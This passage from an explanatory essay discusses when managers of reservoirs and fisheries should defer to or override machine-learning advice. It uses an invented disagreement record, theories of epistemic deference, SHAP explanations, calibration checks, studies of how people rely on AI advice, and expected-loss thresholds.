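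The claim that machine learning fails outside its training range is too strong, at least for temperature. A manager who finds that tonight's storm exceeds every storm in the data has a good reason to set aside the machine's overall track record, but that alone does not justify an override. An event that breaks a local record may still resemble events from other places in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, perhaps because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. A model trained on a single reservoir has no such examples, and neither does a fishery model built on thirty years of data from one stock.

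### Private information and the broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which one fact justifies departing from a formula. The formula predicts from a man's past habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema this week, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the prediction, because the injury will keep the man from going and broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula.

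When formulas and human experts use the same evidence, the formulas predict at least as reliably and usually more so. Bishop and Trout call this general pattern the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. They state the rule for predictions about people, though one of their examples comes from farming, where a formula predicted the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did. The rule doesn't apply when the expert has private information, because the expert and the formula then have different evidence.

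At the invented reservoir, a broken leg might be a phone call from the operator of an upstream dam, who has to empty the reservoir behind it tonight because a gate is damaged. The machine's inputs don't reflect this because the water hasn't reached any gauge yet. Anyone can confirm the news by calling the operator back, and the release directly affects how much water will arrive.

Few facts are this decisive. In a 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a clinician can beat a formula by noticing a rare fact, but concluded that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers). They thought experts would be more accurate overall if they relied on the formula alone.

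If the machine is right in 75 percent of disagreements, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1. A new fact brings them down to even only if it turns up three times as often when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The phone call easily passes this test. A wind direction that is twice as common before the machine's mistakes does not, because it leaves the odds at 3 to 2, and the machine is still right 60 percent of the time. For ordinary storms in the invented record, the machine was right in 26 of 28 disagreements. Those odds are 13 to 1, so a fact would have to turn up 13 times as often when the machine is wrong to bring them down to even.

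The record also already includes the manager's usual local knowledge. The manager knew the valley just as well during the 40 past disagreements, and the machine was still right in 30 of them. Using that knowledge as a reason to override tonight would count it twice. To justify an override, a fact has to be unusual even for this manager. Experts may find too many exceptions partly because every storm has some distinctive feature, and a person who knows the river well will notice more of these features.

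### Different objectives

Suppose a system recommends opening a fishery in March because this gives the largest catch for the year. The manager would keep it closed until May because the fish spawn in April. The system's forecasts of the catch and the loss of eggs may be the same as the manager's. If so, the system's forecasting record is irrelevant to the disagreement.

To find out why they disagree, the manager can assume the machine's forecast is true and ask which action would then best serve the manager's own objectives. If the answer is still to wait until May, the manager and the machine disagree about what matters. If the answer changes to March, they disagreed about the forecast, and the manager can go back to asking whose forecast is more reliable. The test requires a system that reports its forecast separately from its recommendation, which a buyer can ask for.

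A forecast can also have a built-in objective. If a manager warns that the river might reach six metres and a machine forecasts four, the two may not conflict, because four could be the average outcome and six the highest that is reasonably likely. The manager should first find out whether the machine's number is an average, the most likely value or an upper limit.

### When only judgment differs

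Sometimes none of the checks explains the disagreement. The gauges work, the storm is of a familiar size, the manager has no special information, and the machine's objective matches the manager's. Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own opinion when a more reliable source contradicts it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines.

On the *pre-emption* view, associated with the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the verdict of a more reliable authority replaces your own reasons. The argument is that if the authority has a better track record than you, each time you override it for your own reasons you are more likely to lose accuracy than gain it. In the invented record, a manager who always followed the machine would have been right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. A manager who overrode it in a quarter of them, chosen at random,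 would have been right in about 25.

On the *total-evidence* view, the authority's verdict is another reason, often a weighty one, to add to those you already have. Its defenders can reply that nobody overrides at random. If the manager had followed the machine in the 28 disagreements about ordinary storms and overridden it in the 12 about extreme ones, the manager would have been right in 26 of the first group and 8 of the second. That is 34 of the 40, which is better than always following. The sample of extreme storms is small, and the rule was chosen with hindsight, but the example shows that the argument for pre-emption holds only where the manager cannot tell good overrides from bad ones.

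The argument also assumes a choice between two answers. When both sides forecast a number, an average of the two can beat the better forecaster. Let the typical errors (standard deviations) of the machine and the manager be *s* and *t*, with no consistent bias, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. The best weight for the manager's forecast is then

(s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst).

If the machine's typical error is 10 centimetres of river level, the manager's is 15, and their errors are independent, the best combined forecast gives the manager's estimate about 31 percent of the weight. Its typical error is about 8.3 centimetres, so the manager's estimate helps even though it is less accurate than the machine's. But the manager's weight falls to zero once the correlation between their errors reaches two thirds, which is quite possible when both rely on the same gauges and weather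 forecast. Pre-emption is then the right policy, because the manager's opinion adds nothing to the machine's forecast.

Lange rejects pre-emption for machines on other grounds, arguing that opacity makes its known problems worse. Users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. A machine shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. And a user who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained output is left with none. These are good arguments against following blindly. They give less support to the claim that the manager's opinion improves accuracy, which has to be tested with the kind of evidence worked through above.

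### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange's alternative is a rule. A user should defer to a system of proven reliability by default, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

- *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- *Signs of unreliability*: evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
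- *Novel evidence*: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers. In practice this is close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions, although Lange calls it a total-evidence view. He expects the difference to have a practical benefit, because people who must watch for exceptions keep using their skills.

A user can check for domain mismatch if the supplier documents its tests. Lange refers to the domain in which a system has been validated, which is a better boundary than the range of the training data. The heat records of 2022 exceeded anything in the local training data, but researchers have now tested several systems on them. A storm of familiar size, however, may come in a season for which nobody has tested the system.

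Signs of unreliability require a log, because one memorable failure is not a recurring error.

The ground of conflicting authority gives no guidance if the manager counts as a comparably reliable authority, because every disagreement then suspends deference. Only the disagreement record can show whether the manager does count. At the invented reservoir, where the machine is right three times as often, the manager does not count for most storms. A second machine may also be less independent than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the machine-learning weather models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data, so agreement between two such models adds little. A physics-based model that disagrees with both is a better reason to stop and investigate.

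Novel evidence is the hardest ground to apply because it seems to require knowing what information an opaque system used. Users can learn part of this from the list of inputs, which is usually short and available from the supplier, even if the system's weights are impossible to follow. If the list contains only river levels, rainfall and temperature, the system cannot have used a phone call from upstream.

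The list of inputs doesn't reliably show which facts affected the output. A listed fact may have had almost no effect, and an unlisted one may have had an indirect effect. For example, a manager may hear by phone that an upstream dam is releasing water. An hour later the water reaches a gauge, and the machine's next forecast rises. If the manager then adds more water because of the call, he counts the same release twice. The list helps even less with images, because a satellite picture may show a clearing that nobody thought to list.

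Lange's wording is also easy to satisfy, because it is nearly always plausible that a machine did not account for something. Clinicians who see too many exceptions could justify all of them this way. A stricter version would require the manager to name the fact, confirm that the inputs do not capture it even indirectly, and judge whether it is strong enough to outweigh the odds.

The list does not include a difference in objectives. Lange deals with systems that supply information, but a person can accept all of a machine's information and still reject its recommendation. Managers who receive recommended actions therefore have to check for a difference in objectives themselves.

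He also concedes that few current systems qualify for deference by default. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, a way to keep checking its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four grounds applies. In his view, some narrow medical imaging systems come close. A new reservoir system with no local record doesn't, so the manager has no duty to defer to it and can treat its output as one piece of evidence among several.

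### Opaque human experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that opacity alone is not a reason to withhold deference, because people already defer reasonably to human experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. A family that leaves home before a hurricane relies on meteorologists who could not fully explain their calculations without giving the family years of training. Ross concludes that people ask for transparency mainly because they want to know whether they can trust a process. If they can find that out another way, they may use an opaque system, even when the stakes are high.

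The comparison fits a reservoir manager imperfectly. The family has no competing forecast, but the manager is also an expert, so the case is closer to two specialists disagreeing. Human experts also have safeguards that a machine may lack, such as colleagues who can follow and criticise their reasoning. Lange adds that even when an expert gives no reasons, other people share enough background with the expert to reconstruct some of the thinking.

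Ross's argument defeats one common reason for overriding the machine, that nobody can see how it reached its answer. But a manager who wants to know whether a forecast allows for water from the upstream dam can ask a hydrologist, whereas with the machine, the manager has to check the list of inputs.

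## What an explanation or a confidence figure can settle

Some systems give a reason or a confidence figure with the recommendation. Either may supply what the reservoir manager was missing, since a list of inputs shows what a machine could have used but not how it used it. How useful the reason or figure is depends on how the system produces it and whether the manager can check it against something outside the system.

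### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Suppose the reservoir's system were a single rule: recommend a release if forecasters expect more than 60 millimetres of rain and the ground is already wet, and otherwise recommend holding. A manager who disagreed could see which condition hadn't been met, and that the rule takes no account of water from the dam upstream. With a model this simple, the explanation is the model itself. But a readable model can still be wrong, like the salmon model that ignored the ages of the fish.

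To explain an opaque model, a separate program has to compare the model's inputs and outputs afterwards, which produces a *post hoc* explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, argues that such explanations must be wrong. If one were completely faithful, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the model. Her argument shows that a post hoc explanation leaves something out, but the omission may not matter for the question being asked. A manager needs much less than a full copy of the model to find out whether a broken gauge affected tonight's forecast.

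Readable models have sometimes performed worse than opaque ones on complex tasks. A buyer can test both on the same past storms, and if the readable model does about as well, the buyer has little reason to accept the opaque one.

### How SHAP divides up a forecast

Recent studies of drought, groundwater and reservoir temperature all use the same post hoc method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It takes the difference between a model's forecast for one case and its average forecast, and divides that difference among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to share the proceeds of joint work among people whose contributions depend on who else takes part.

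Suppose the system at the hypothetical reservoir forecasts peak inflow from three inputs: the rain forecast, the wetness of the ground and an upstream gauge reading. With all three at their average values, it forecasts 100 cubic metres per second. With tonight's values it forecasts 135, low enough that it recommends holding the water. To calculate each input's contribution, a program runs the model with every combination of tonight's and average values.

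| Inputs set to tonight's values | Forecast peak inflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Rain | 160 |
| Ground | 120 |
| Gauge | 60 |
| Rain and ground | 220 |
| Rain and gauge | 100 |
| Ground and gauge | 70 |
| All three | 135 |

The rain's effect on the forecast depends on which inputs have already been added. If the rain is added first, it raises the forecast from 100 to 160, a gain of 60. If it is added after the wet ground, it raises the forecast from 120 to 220, a gain of 100, because this model has learned that rain runs off wet ground. Three inputs can be added in six orders, and across those orders the rain adds 60, 60, 100, 65, 40 and 65. The average, 65, is its SHAP value. The same calculation gives +30 for the ground and −60 for the gauge. Adding all three values to the starting figure of 100 gives the model's forecast: 100 + 65 + 30 − 60 = 135.

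In general, the value for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where *n* is the number of inputs, v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in the set S have tonight's values, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. Adding all the values to the average forecast always gives back the actual forecast. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) uses this additive form to explain neural networks that predict groundwater levels. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million, and software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also tends to average over many past readings where this example uses a single average value.

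### What the division exposes and what it misses

Now suppose that rain has been falling upstream for six hours. The gauge's reading should be rising, yet it is lowering the forecast by 60, so the manager has reason to check this gauge first. A colleague drives there and finds it stuck. In a real system with dozens of inputs, this breakdown of the forecast could save hours of checking.

Staff can't correct the forecast by removing the −60 from the sum, which would give 195. The model forecasts 220 when the gauge is at its average value. The two figures differ because the gauge's effect depends on the other two inputs. SHAP values describe one forecast and don't show what the model would forecast with a different reading.

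The values also don't show whether a relation the model has learned still holds. The +30 for wet ground describes how the model uses that input, so if a fire burned the slopes last summer and rain now runs off them faster, the +30 stays the same even though the true effect has changed. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* raises this problem for the kind of neural network that now forecasts rivers most accurately. These networks learn from statistical correlations, and earlier studies found that they behaved unexpectedly under long-term climate shifts.

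Researchers are often reassured when SHAP values fit what they know of the physics. The groundwater study reports that pumping and recharge mattered most and rainfall less, as one would expect in a dry region. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Reservoir Water Temperatures* (2025), strong wind mostly lowered one model's predicted temperature, which is also plausible. Although an absurd pattern would have been a good reason to distrust these models, a plausible one is a weaker reason to trust them, because a model can get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong.

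The breakdown leaves out any input the model lacks. If the operator of the upstream dam is emptying a reservoir tonight, the breakdown has no line for it, but the listed values still add up exactly to the forecast, which makes the breakdown look more complete than it is.

The three values also depend on what the supplier compares tonight with. If the comparison is an average storm, for which the model forecasts 150, the values have to add up to −15 instead of +35. The manager would then read an explanation of why the inflow will be low rather than high, although the forecast is the same.

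Rankings of inputs can be unstable as well. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales* (2026) trained drought models for Bangladesh five times, changing only the random starting point. For drought measured over three or six months, the same three inputs took the top three places every time. For drought measured over twelve months, only the top place stayed the same, and the researchers declined to interpret the lower ones. A manager who sees the ranking from a single run can't tell how much of it would hold in another run.

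A single value per input also hides timing, which a perturbation test can show. Staff raise the rain in the input data for one hour, change nothing else, and note when the forecast inflow responds. If water from the upper valley takes nine hours to arrive and the forecast rises after two, the model has learned something wrong. *Climate Change and Water Levels in the Great Lakes* (Gnegy and Pomeroy, 2026) pairs SHAP with a perturbation method to recover time lags in the lakes' water levels. Lags recovered this way describe the model's behaviour, so staff still need to compare them with measurements.

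### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, advised them based on photographs and technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the details, or both.

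| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62.4% |
| With explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65.4% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% | 62.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% | 65.0% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, a gain that only just reached statistical significance. People followed the advice more often, which helped because 75 percent of it was right, but they did not get better at spotting the wrong advice. Seeing the two separate verdicts made them significantly less likely to reject wrong advice. When the verdicts agreed, participants seem to have taken this as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. In a real system, agreement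 may well be informative. When the verdicts differed, seeing them had no effect. Every group would have done better by always following the advice.

The benefit therefore depends on how often the advice is right. With explanations, people followed right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. If the advice is right 75 percent of the time, the gain is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. In the manager's past disagreements about extreme storms, the machine was right only a third of the time. If people reacted to such advice the same way, the gain from explanations would disappear, and separate verdicts would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive does the most harm where the machine is least accurate. An independent tie-break avoids this problem because the second expert never sees the explanation.

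Findings about used cars may not apply to reservoirs, and because these participants saw the advice from the start, we can't tell how many would have disagreed with it on their own. But earlier research mostly found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which machine advice improved people's performance and explanations added no further improvement. Other studies in their review found that explanations made people accept advice whether it was right or wrong. In one exception, people who saw explanations that contradicted themselves relied less on the wrong answers in particular.

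*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested showing people two answers instead of one. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 percent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was too small to rule out chance.

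Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations with a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some saw only the machine's output, while others also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the output. The maps raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. They also made the radiologists more likely to overrule the machine when it was wrong, an effect not seen in the used-car buyers.

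The most likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists could check the explanation. A highlighted patch shows a specialist which part of an image to examine, and they can judge it for themselves, whereas a paragraph arguing that a car is overpriced mostly gives a buyer more to agree with. Mishra and colleagues mention research suggesting that reliance depends less on the explanation itself than on whether people can verify the claim independently. For a dam manager, "the Mill Lane gauge lowered the forecast" is more useful than "overall conditions suggest a moderate inflow" because it identifies a specific gauge that someone can check.

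Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold machines to too high a standard, since human experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgments either. This is a fair reply to the demand for a perfect copy of the machine's reasoning, but it is less persuasive against another finding they report, that explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A buyer can test for this by asking the supplier to run the explanation tool on an untrained version of the model. If staff can't tell those explanations from the trained model's, the tool is useless for deciding when to override.

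### Evidence about the manager's own plan

Most explanation tools give reasons for the machine's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that they instead help people test their own ideas. He compares an adviser called Bluster, who always gives an answer and argues for it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you plan to do and lays out the evidence for and against it. At the reservoir, the manager would enter a plan to release water tonight, and the tool would list facts for it, such as wet ground and a rising river, and against it, such as a storm track that has moved north. It would do the same for holding the water, without recommending either option.

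Miller argues that this matches how experts work. They form a likely hypothesis quickly, and the good ones then look for evidence for and against it. A recommendation can interrupt this by fixing their attention on one option. He intends the method for important decisions that are rare enough to leave time for thought, so it suits a release before a storm better than the hourly running of a greenhouse.

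His paper argues for the proposal but does not test it. The closest evidence he cites comes from experiments that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. Forcing them slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked it less than the alternatives. The evidence that a tool lists would also come from a model, so a stuck gauge could still make that evidence wrong.

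Before an ordinary storm, hiding the machine's recommendation would also take away the manager's most useful information, because the machine has nearly always been right in such disagreements. The proposal looks better for extreme storms, where the machine has done worse, or for a new system with no record.

### Why hiding the reason can persuade an expert

Experts also care what others think of them. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an expert who disagrees with a machine for one of two reasons. In an *attention difference*, the machine used a fact that the expert missed. In a *comprehension difference*, both had the same facts but differed on which ones mattered. Experts find it easier to give way in an attention difference, since missing a fact doesn't mean that their judgment is poor.

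To illustrate the model, suppose a skilled manager thinks the machine is 80 percent likely to be right if it detected something the manager missed, but only 40 percent likely if it weighed the same facts differently. The manager considers these two explanations for the disagreement equally likely. If the machine gives no reason, the manager averages the two figures, gets 60 percent and follows the advice (assuming that wrongly following and wrongly overriding are equally bad). If the machine gives its reason, the manager follows the advice only if it detected something new.

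So the unexplained advice is more persuasive but worse for this manager. Always following it is right 60 percent of the time, while following only the new facts is right 70 percent of the time on average (80 percent in one situation and 60 percent in the other).

Reputation can reverse this. Suppose the machine is right 70 percent of the time when it disagrees with a less skilled manager, even when both weigh the same facts. This manager should always follow the machine, and would then be right 75 percent of the time. But if colleagues can see that the dispute is about judgment, and skilled managers override the machine in such disputes, the weaker manager may override it too in order to look skilled. Accuracy then falls to 55 percent. If the machine gives no reasons, everyone follows it, and following no longer makes anyone look weak. With these numbers, hiding the reasons lowers each skilled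 manager's accuracy by 10 points and raises each weaker manager's by 20, so average accuracy improves once weaker managers make up more than a third of the staff.

Li and colleagues derive the result for perfectly rational experts and do not test it on real ones. In the used-car experiment, people followed advice more when it was explained, but those explanations gave arguments for a verdict. In the theory, an explanation only reveals what information the machine had and how it was weighted. The theory is not a good reason to buy an opaque system, because an organisation can reduce the loss of face in other ways. For example, Li and colleagues consider letting experts consult the machine privately, so that nobody sees whether they deferred to it.

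In their model, an expert who sees the machine's evidence may feel able to judge the advice without looking further, while one who sees only a recommendation has more to gain from ordering another test or calling a colleague. Anyone who reads an explanation should therefore still make the checks they would have made without it.

### Checking a confidence figure

A confidence figure may be simpler to use than an explanation, because the manager can compare it directly with the follow threshold, but this works only if the figure is calibrated. Staff can check calibration by grouping past advice by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with how often the advice in each group was right.

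The calibration check has to cover disagreements separately. Suppose that on 50 of the 200 storms in the invented record, the system stated a confidence of about 80 percent and was right on 40, which is perfect calibration. The manager had agreed with it on 40 of those 50 storms, and it was right on 35 of them. On the 10 where they disagreed, it was right only 5 times. When the two disagree, a stated 80 percent would therefore mean a chance of being right closer to 50 percent. Ten cases is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval is only about 76 percent.

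The *Brier score* measures how good a set of probabilities is. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero, and always stating 50 percent gives 0.25. A figure of 80 percent scores 0.04 when the advice is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes worsen the average heavily.

Staff can correct a badly calibrated system with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each stated figure with how often advice given at about that figure has been right, without reversing the order of any two figures. If advice given at 90 percent has been right 70 percent of the time, the manager reads 90 as 70. The correction needs many cases. If the manager's 40 disagreements were split into five equal groups of eight, a group with six right would be compatible with long-run rates from 41 to 93 percent.

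No correction can help if the system is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-5-mini. After isotonic regression, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.174, not far below the roughly 0.21 it would have scored by claiming its average accuracy of 69 percent on every question. Using the confidence figures to choose between the model's answer and the participants' raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, because the model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. There was also little room to improve, since people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions. At the invented reservoir, the equivalent share is 5 percent of storms.

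### Equally accurate models with different answers

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers for the same case, because different patterns can fit past data about equally well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened at a selective American university, using two models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 by their chance of admission. The models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two. In a test on early applicants, the first model ranked a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one 80.9 percent of the time, and the second did so 82.0 percent of the time. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The average difference across all applicants,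 including those with identical scores, was 1.5 points.

For each application, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the estimated chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. They conclude that expert judgment largely kept the arbitrary differences between the models from affecting admissions.

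That is the most likely reading, but the result is less precise than it sounds. The standard error is 0.33 points, so the effect could be as large as about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of the applicants shown with the lower score were admitted, so the higher score could have improved an applicant's chances by up to a quarter. The experiment also does not show that the officers used the scores well, since an officer who ignored them entirely would have produced the same result. Admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer to check against.

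For a reservoir manager, the gap between the two models matters more than the officers' response to it. A single score or confidence figure doesn't show how much the result depends on arbitrary choices in building the model. A supplier can check this by training several versions on slightly different sets of past storms and running them all on tonight's data. If three of five versions recommend holding the water and two recommend releasing it, a confidence of 90 percent from the version in use deserves little weight. If all five agree, arbitrary choices probably did not decide the answer, though the versions can still share a mistake.

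### Systems that sometimes withhold advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a system that advises only some of the time. In an online experiment, 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They chose first, then saw the machine's advice and could change their minds. For one group, the machine withheld its advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

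Among the roughly 30 percent who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance rose from 38.2 percent with constant advice to 53.3 percent with selective advice. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to reduced mental effort, because confident people no longer had to keep weighing the machine's advice against their own judgment. The participants were not professionals, but the pattern fits the radiologists who stopped engaging with a machine when reconciling its output with their own judgment took too much effort.

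The experiment shows that selective advice can make confident people more receptive, but not that it makes them more accurate. The machine withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. Each question also had two good answers, so accepting advice often meant swapping one good choice for another. On two questions, one group received no advice while the other received a recommendation to pick the alternative good answer, whatever they had chosen. Part of the effect may therefore come from sparing people pointless objections to their choices. An exploratory analysis suggests that the confident participants accepted more of the advice that would have improved their decisions, but this needs a separate test.

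At a real reservoir, much would depend on when the system withholds advice. If it did so when tonight's rain exceeded anything in its tests, the manager would avoid its least reliable recommendations. Withholding advice whenever its confidence is low would help much less if that confidence doesn't predict its mistakes. Staff also need to know which rule applies, because on the evening before a storm someone could easily take "no advice available" to mean that they don't need to release water.

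## Weighing the two possible errors

Once the manager has a rough probability that the machine is right, the next step is to consider how bad each mistake would be. The severity of the two mistakes together determines the follow threshold.

Let p be the probability that the machine is right, L_F the loss from following wrong advice, and L_O the loss from overriding right advice. Following costs something only when the machine is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_F. Overriding costs something only when the machine is right, so its expected loss is p × L_O. Following is the better choice when

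(1 − p) × L_F < p × L_O,

which rearranges to

p > L_F / (L_F + L_O).

The fraction on the right is the follow threshold.

Suppose that at the invented reservoir, holding the water before a strong storm would cause 40 million in flood damage, and releasing it before a weak one would cost the farms 10 million. The threshold is 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.80. The machine has been right in 75 percent of past disagreements, which is just below the threshold. Holding the water, as the machine advises, has an expected loss of 0.25 × 40 million, or 10 million. Releasing it has an expected loss of 0.75 × 10 million, or 7.5 million. The manager should therefore override the machine even though it is probably right.

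Now suppose the machine recommends a release and the manager would rather hold. Wrongly following would cost the farms 10 million, while wrongly overriding would flood the town at a cost of 40 million, so the threshold drops to 0.20. With the same 75 percent record, the expected loss is 2.5 million from following and 30 million from overriding. The manager should follow this advice, even if the machine were right only one time in four.

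### What to count as a loss

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

| Loss from wrongly following, compared with wrongly overriding | Follow threshold |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

The table is often easier to read from right to left. If the machine is right 75 percent of the time, the advice to hold is worth following only if a flood would do less than three times the harm of a shortage. Most managers could probably say whether a flood would be more than three times as bad as a shortage, even though few could estimate its cost to the nearest million.

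Each loss should include only the extra harm that the mistake causes. If a strong storm would flood some cellars even after a release, the damage to those cellars doesn't belong in the 40 million.

The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. An unnecessary release harms farmers, a flood harms townspeople, and each group may reject the other's estimate of the losses. Writing both figures down before the storm helps, since a court may later examine the reasoning, as happened after the 2011 Brisbane flood.

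Applying the same losses to the 40 past disagreements shows how much sorting them by storm size helps. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the machine advised holding every time. Always following it would have cost 400 million, because it was wrong 10 times. Always overriding it would have cost 300 million, although the manager would have been wrong 30 times. Following it for ordinary storms and overriding it for extreme ones would have cost only 120 million. That last figure benefits from hindsight, but the machine was right in 93 percent of the disagreements over ordinary storms, which is well above the threshold, so the manager should follow it in those cases.

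### Permanent, delayed and repeated losses

Suppose a fishery earns 10 million a year. A machine recommends a higher quota, but the manager would keep the current one. If the machine is right, overriding it costs the fleet 3 million in lost catch this year. If it is wrong, the higher quota crashes the stock and closes the fishery for 30 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, those lost earnings are worth about 196 million today, so following the machine has the better expected outcome only if its probability of being right is above 196 / 199, or about 98.5 percent. The machine would need to be right in roughly 200 disagreements in a row for its record alone to support that figure with 95 percent confidence.

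However, a quota that is somewhat too high doesn't always crash a stock. If only one wrong recommendation in ten led to a crash and the rest did no harm, L_F would be 19.6 million and the threshold about 87 percent. Anyone who argues that a loss would be permanent should also estimate how likely it is, because otherwise the argument would rule out any quota increase.

A permanent loss also removes the chance to act on what people learn later. A forester who overrides a machine's advice to fell an old stand can still fell it next year if the evidence for felling improves, so wrongly overriding the advice delays the felling by a year. Once the trees are felled, the forester can no longer act on evidence that they should have been kept.

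Delay matters because people repeat a mistake until they notice it. Suppose one season of overfishing does as much harm as one season of underfishing, but overfishing takes eight seasons to show up in the data and underfishing takes two. The total loss from overfishing is then four times as large, so the confidence needed to follow advice to fish more rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Repetition evens out recoverable losses but raises the chance of a permanent loss, which needs to happen only once. If the reservoir refills every winter, good and bad results average out over many storms, and the manager can rely on expected losses. A 2 percent annual risk of collapse may look acceptable, but over 30 years the chance of a collapse is about 45 percent.

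### The direction of an override and the cost of caution

Suppose a machine recommends a fishing quota of 30,000 tonnes. If a biologist sets it at 20,000 and the machine was right, the fleet can catch many of the other 10,000 tonnes later. If the biologist sets it at 40,000 and the machine was right, nobody can put the extra fish back. If wrongly fishing more does four times as much harm as wrongly fishing less, a biologist who favours the lower quota should override the machine whenever its chance of being right is below 80 percent. One who favours the higher quota should override it only when that chance is below 20 percent. An expert therefore needs much better evidence to override towards heavier use than towards caution.

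At a reservoir it is less clear which choice is the cautious one. Water released tonight is gone for the season, whereas a manager who holds it can still release it in a few hours, if the storm leaves time. But holding is also what endangers the town. (A partial release may reduce both risks.)

Caution also has drawbacks. A low quota reduces crews' wages and the supply of fish for people to eat, and a processing plant that closes for lack of cod may never reopen. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a report for Canada's fisheries minister, described most of Newfoundland's coastal communities as still "utterly dependent" on cod. Caution can also harm habitat. A dam manager who keeps a reservoir low all winter to guard against floods may have too little water left in summer for the fish and wetlands downstream.

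This is a good objection to a rule of always using less when in doubt. The threshold already accounts for it, because L_O includes the loss from unnecessary caution. Before an ordinary storm at the invented reservoir, the expected loss is about 2.9 million if the manager follows the machine's advice to hold and about 9.3 million if the manager overrides it. A manager who released water to be safe would lose over 6 million more on average each time. If a closed plant would never reopen, L_O should include years of lost wages, just as L_F includes years of lost fish.

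### The collapse of the northern cod

Canadian officials faced this problem before machine learning, when they set quotas for the cod off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. They based the quotas on stock assessments that inshore fishers could not check and that contradicted what the fishers saw on the water.

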